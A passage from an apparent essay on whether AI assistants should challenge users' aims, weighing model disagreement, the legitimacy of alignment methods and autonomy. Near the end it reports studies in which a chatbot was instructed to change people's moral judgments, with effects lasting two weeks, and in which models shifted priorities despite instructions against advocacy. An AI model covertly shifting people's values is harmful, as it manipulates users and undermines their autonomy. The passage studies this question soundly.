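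The second crux is whether assistants can reliably identify mistaken ends. According to *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), Sachdeva and van Nuenen found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. If there is a right answer about Sam's aim and two assistants tell him opposite things, at least one is wrong, and he may have no way to tell which. If there is no right answer, neither should present its opinion as a finding.

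According to MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing an AI's values, training it on human feedback, and training it on a written constitution all fail to sufficiently justify its answers where people reasonably disagree about morality. That is a good reason for an assistant to be tentative about how much Sam should want to be rich, but a much weaker reason to be tentative about whether a disabled child should have a carer. So researchers should test whether assistants can distinguish disputed ends from plainly bad ones, since this ability may matter more than which side they take in the disputes.

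The third crux is whether an assistant that voices opinions to millions of people respects their autonomy or weakens it. Anderson and colleagues, who proposed the coach that challenges users, complain that current assistants equate respecting autonomy with deference and treat a user's choice as an order. Schuster and Kilov think that current methods give AI's answers to controversial questions too little political legitimacy, which counts against using such a coach on those questions.

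Consent might answer part of that worry. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) rejects both paternalism and satisfying preferences whether or not they are appropriate. It distinguishes guidance that users have authorised from goals that others have imposed on them. Sam could choose an assistant that challenges him or one that simply follows his instructions. But the people who most need a challenge may not choose one. The woman whose partner talked her into giving up her friends would probably prefer an assistant that helped her write the resignation letter.

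Withholding opinions doesn't make an assistant neutral either. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the models briefly shifted people's priorities even though their instructions ruled out recommending an action or advocating any values. The same paper cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot was instructed to change people's moral judgments, and the changes lasted two weeks. An assistant that withholds its opinions may therefore influence people less, or for less time, than one that tries to persuade them. An opinion that Sam asked for and can easily reject falls between these two cases, and it isn't yet clear how long its effects would last.
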